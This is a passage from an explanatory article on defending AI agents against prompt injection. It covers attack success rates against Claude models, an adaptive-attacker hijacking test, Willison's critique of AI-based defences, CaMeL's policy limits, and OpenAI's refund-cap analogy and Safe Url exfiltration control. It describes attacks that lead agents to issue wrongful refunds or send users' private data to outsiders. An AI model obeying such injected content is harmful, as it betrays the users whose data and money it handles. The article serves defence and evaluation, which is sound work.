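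Anthropic took a similar view in November 2025, calling prompt injection "far from a solved problem". An adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, and in 1.4 per cent when Anthropic added its safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even a 1 per cent success rate was a meaningful risk.

By August 2026, attacks succeeded much less often. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents running Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so the models' resistance comes mostly from training. However, the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the new ones. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes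 changes themselves.

Testers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence have defeated many filters and trained defences. Willison therefore rejects using more AI to solve prompt injection, arguing that "in application security 99% is a failing grade" because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent. His argument holds for an attacker who can retry with little effort. It is less persuasive when the damage is small and reversible. A company may reasonably accept a few wrongful refunds of $10 if the alternative is an agent that completes a fifth fewer tasks.

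CaMeL's guarantee extends only to what its policies cover, and a missing or mistaken policy can fail every time, for every attacker. A trained model might at least detect that something was wrong. The choice between restricting an agent in advance and relying on training also depends on the agent's job. A browser agent would lose much of its usefulness if it had to plan everything in advance, so it has to rely heavily on training. A refund agent has a handful of tools and a written rulebook, so its operator would give up far less by restricting it in advance.

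OpenAI has itself moved towards limiting the damage a deceived agent can do. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, March 2026) compares an agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so ordinary software limits how much any customer can receive. OpenAI recommends placing an agent under the same controls a human would have in that job. It expects sufficiently intelligent models to eventually resist deception better than people do, but says using them won't always be practical or affordable.

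ChatGPT already has one control of this kind, called Safe Url. According to OpenAI, most attacks try to make the assistant send private information from a conversation to an outsider, and training usually makes it refuse. When training fails, Safe Url is meant to detect that the assistant is about to send the information. It then either blocks the transmission or shows the user what the assistant would send and asks for confirmation. Blocking is safer, given how few of Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous request.
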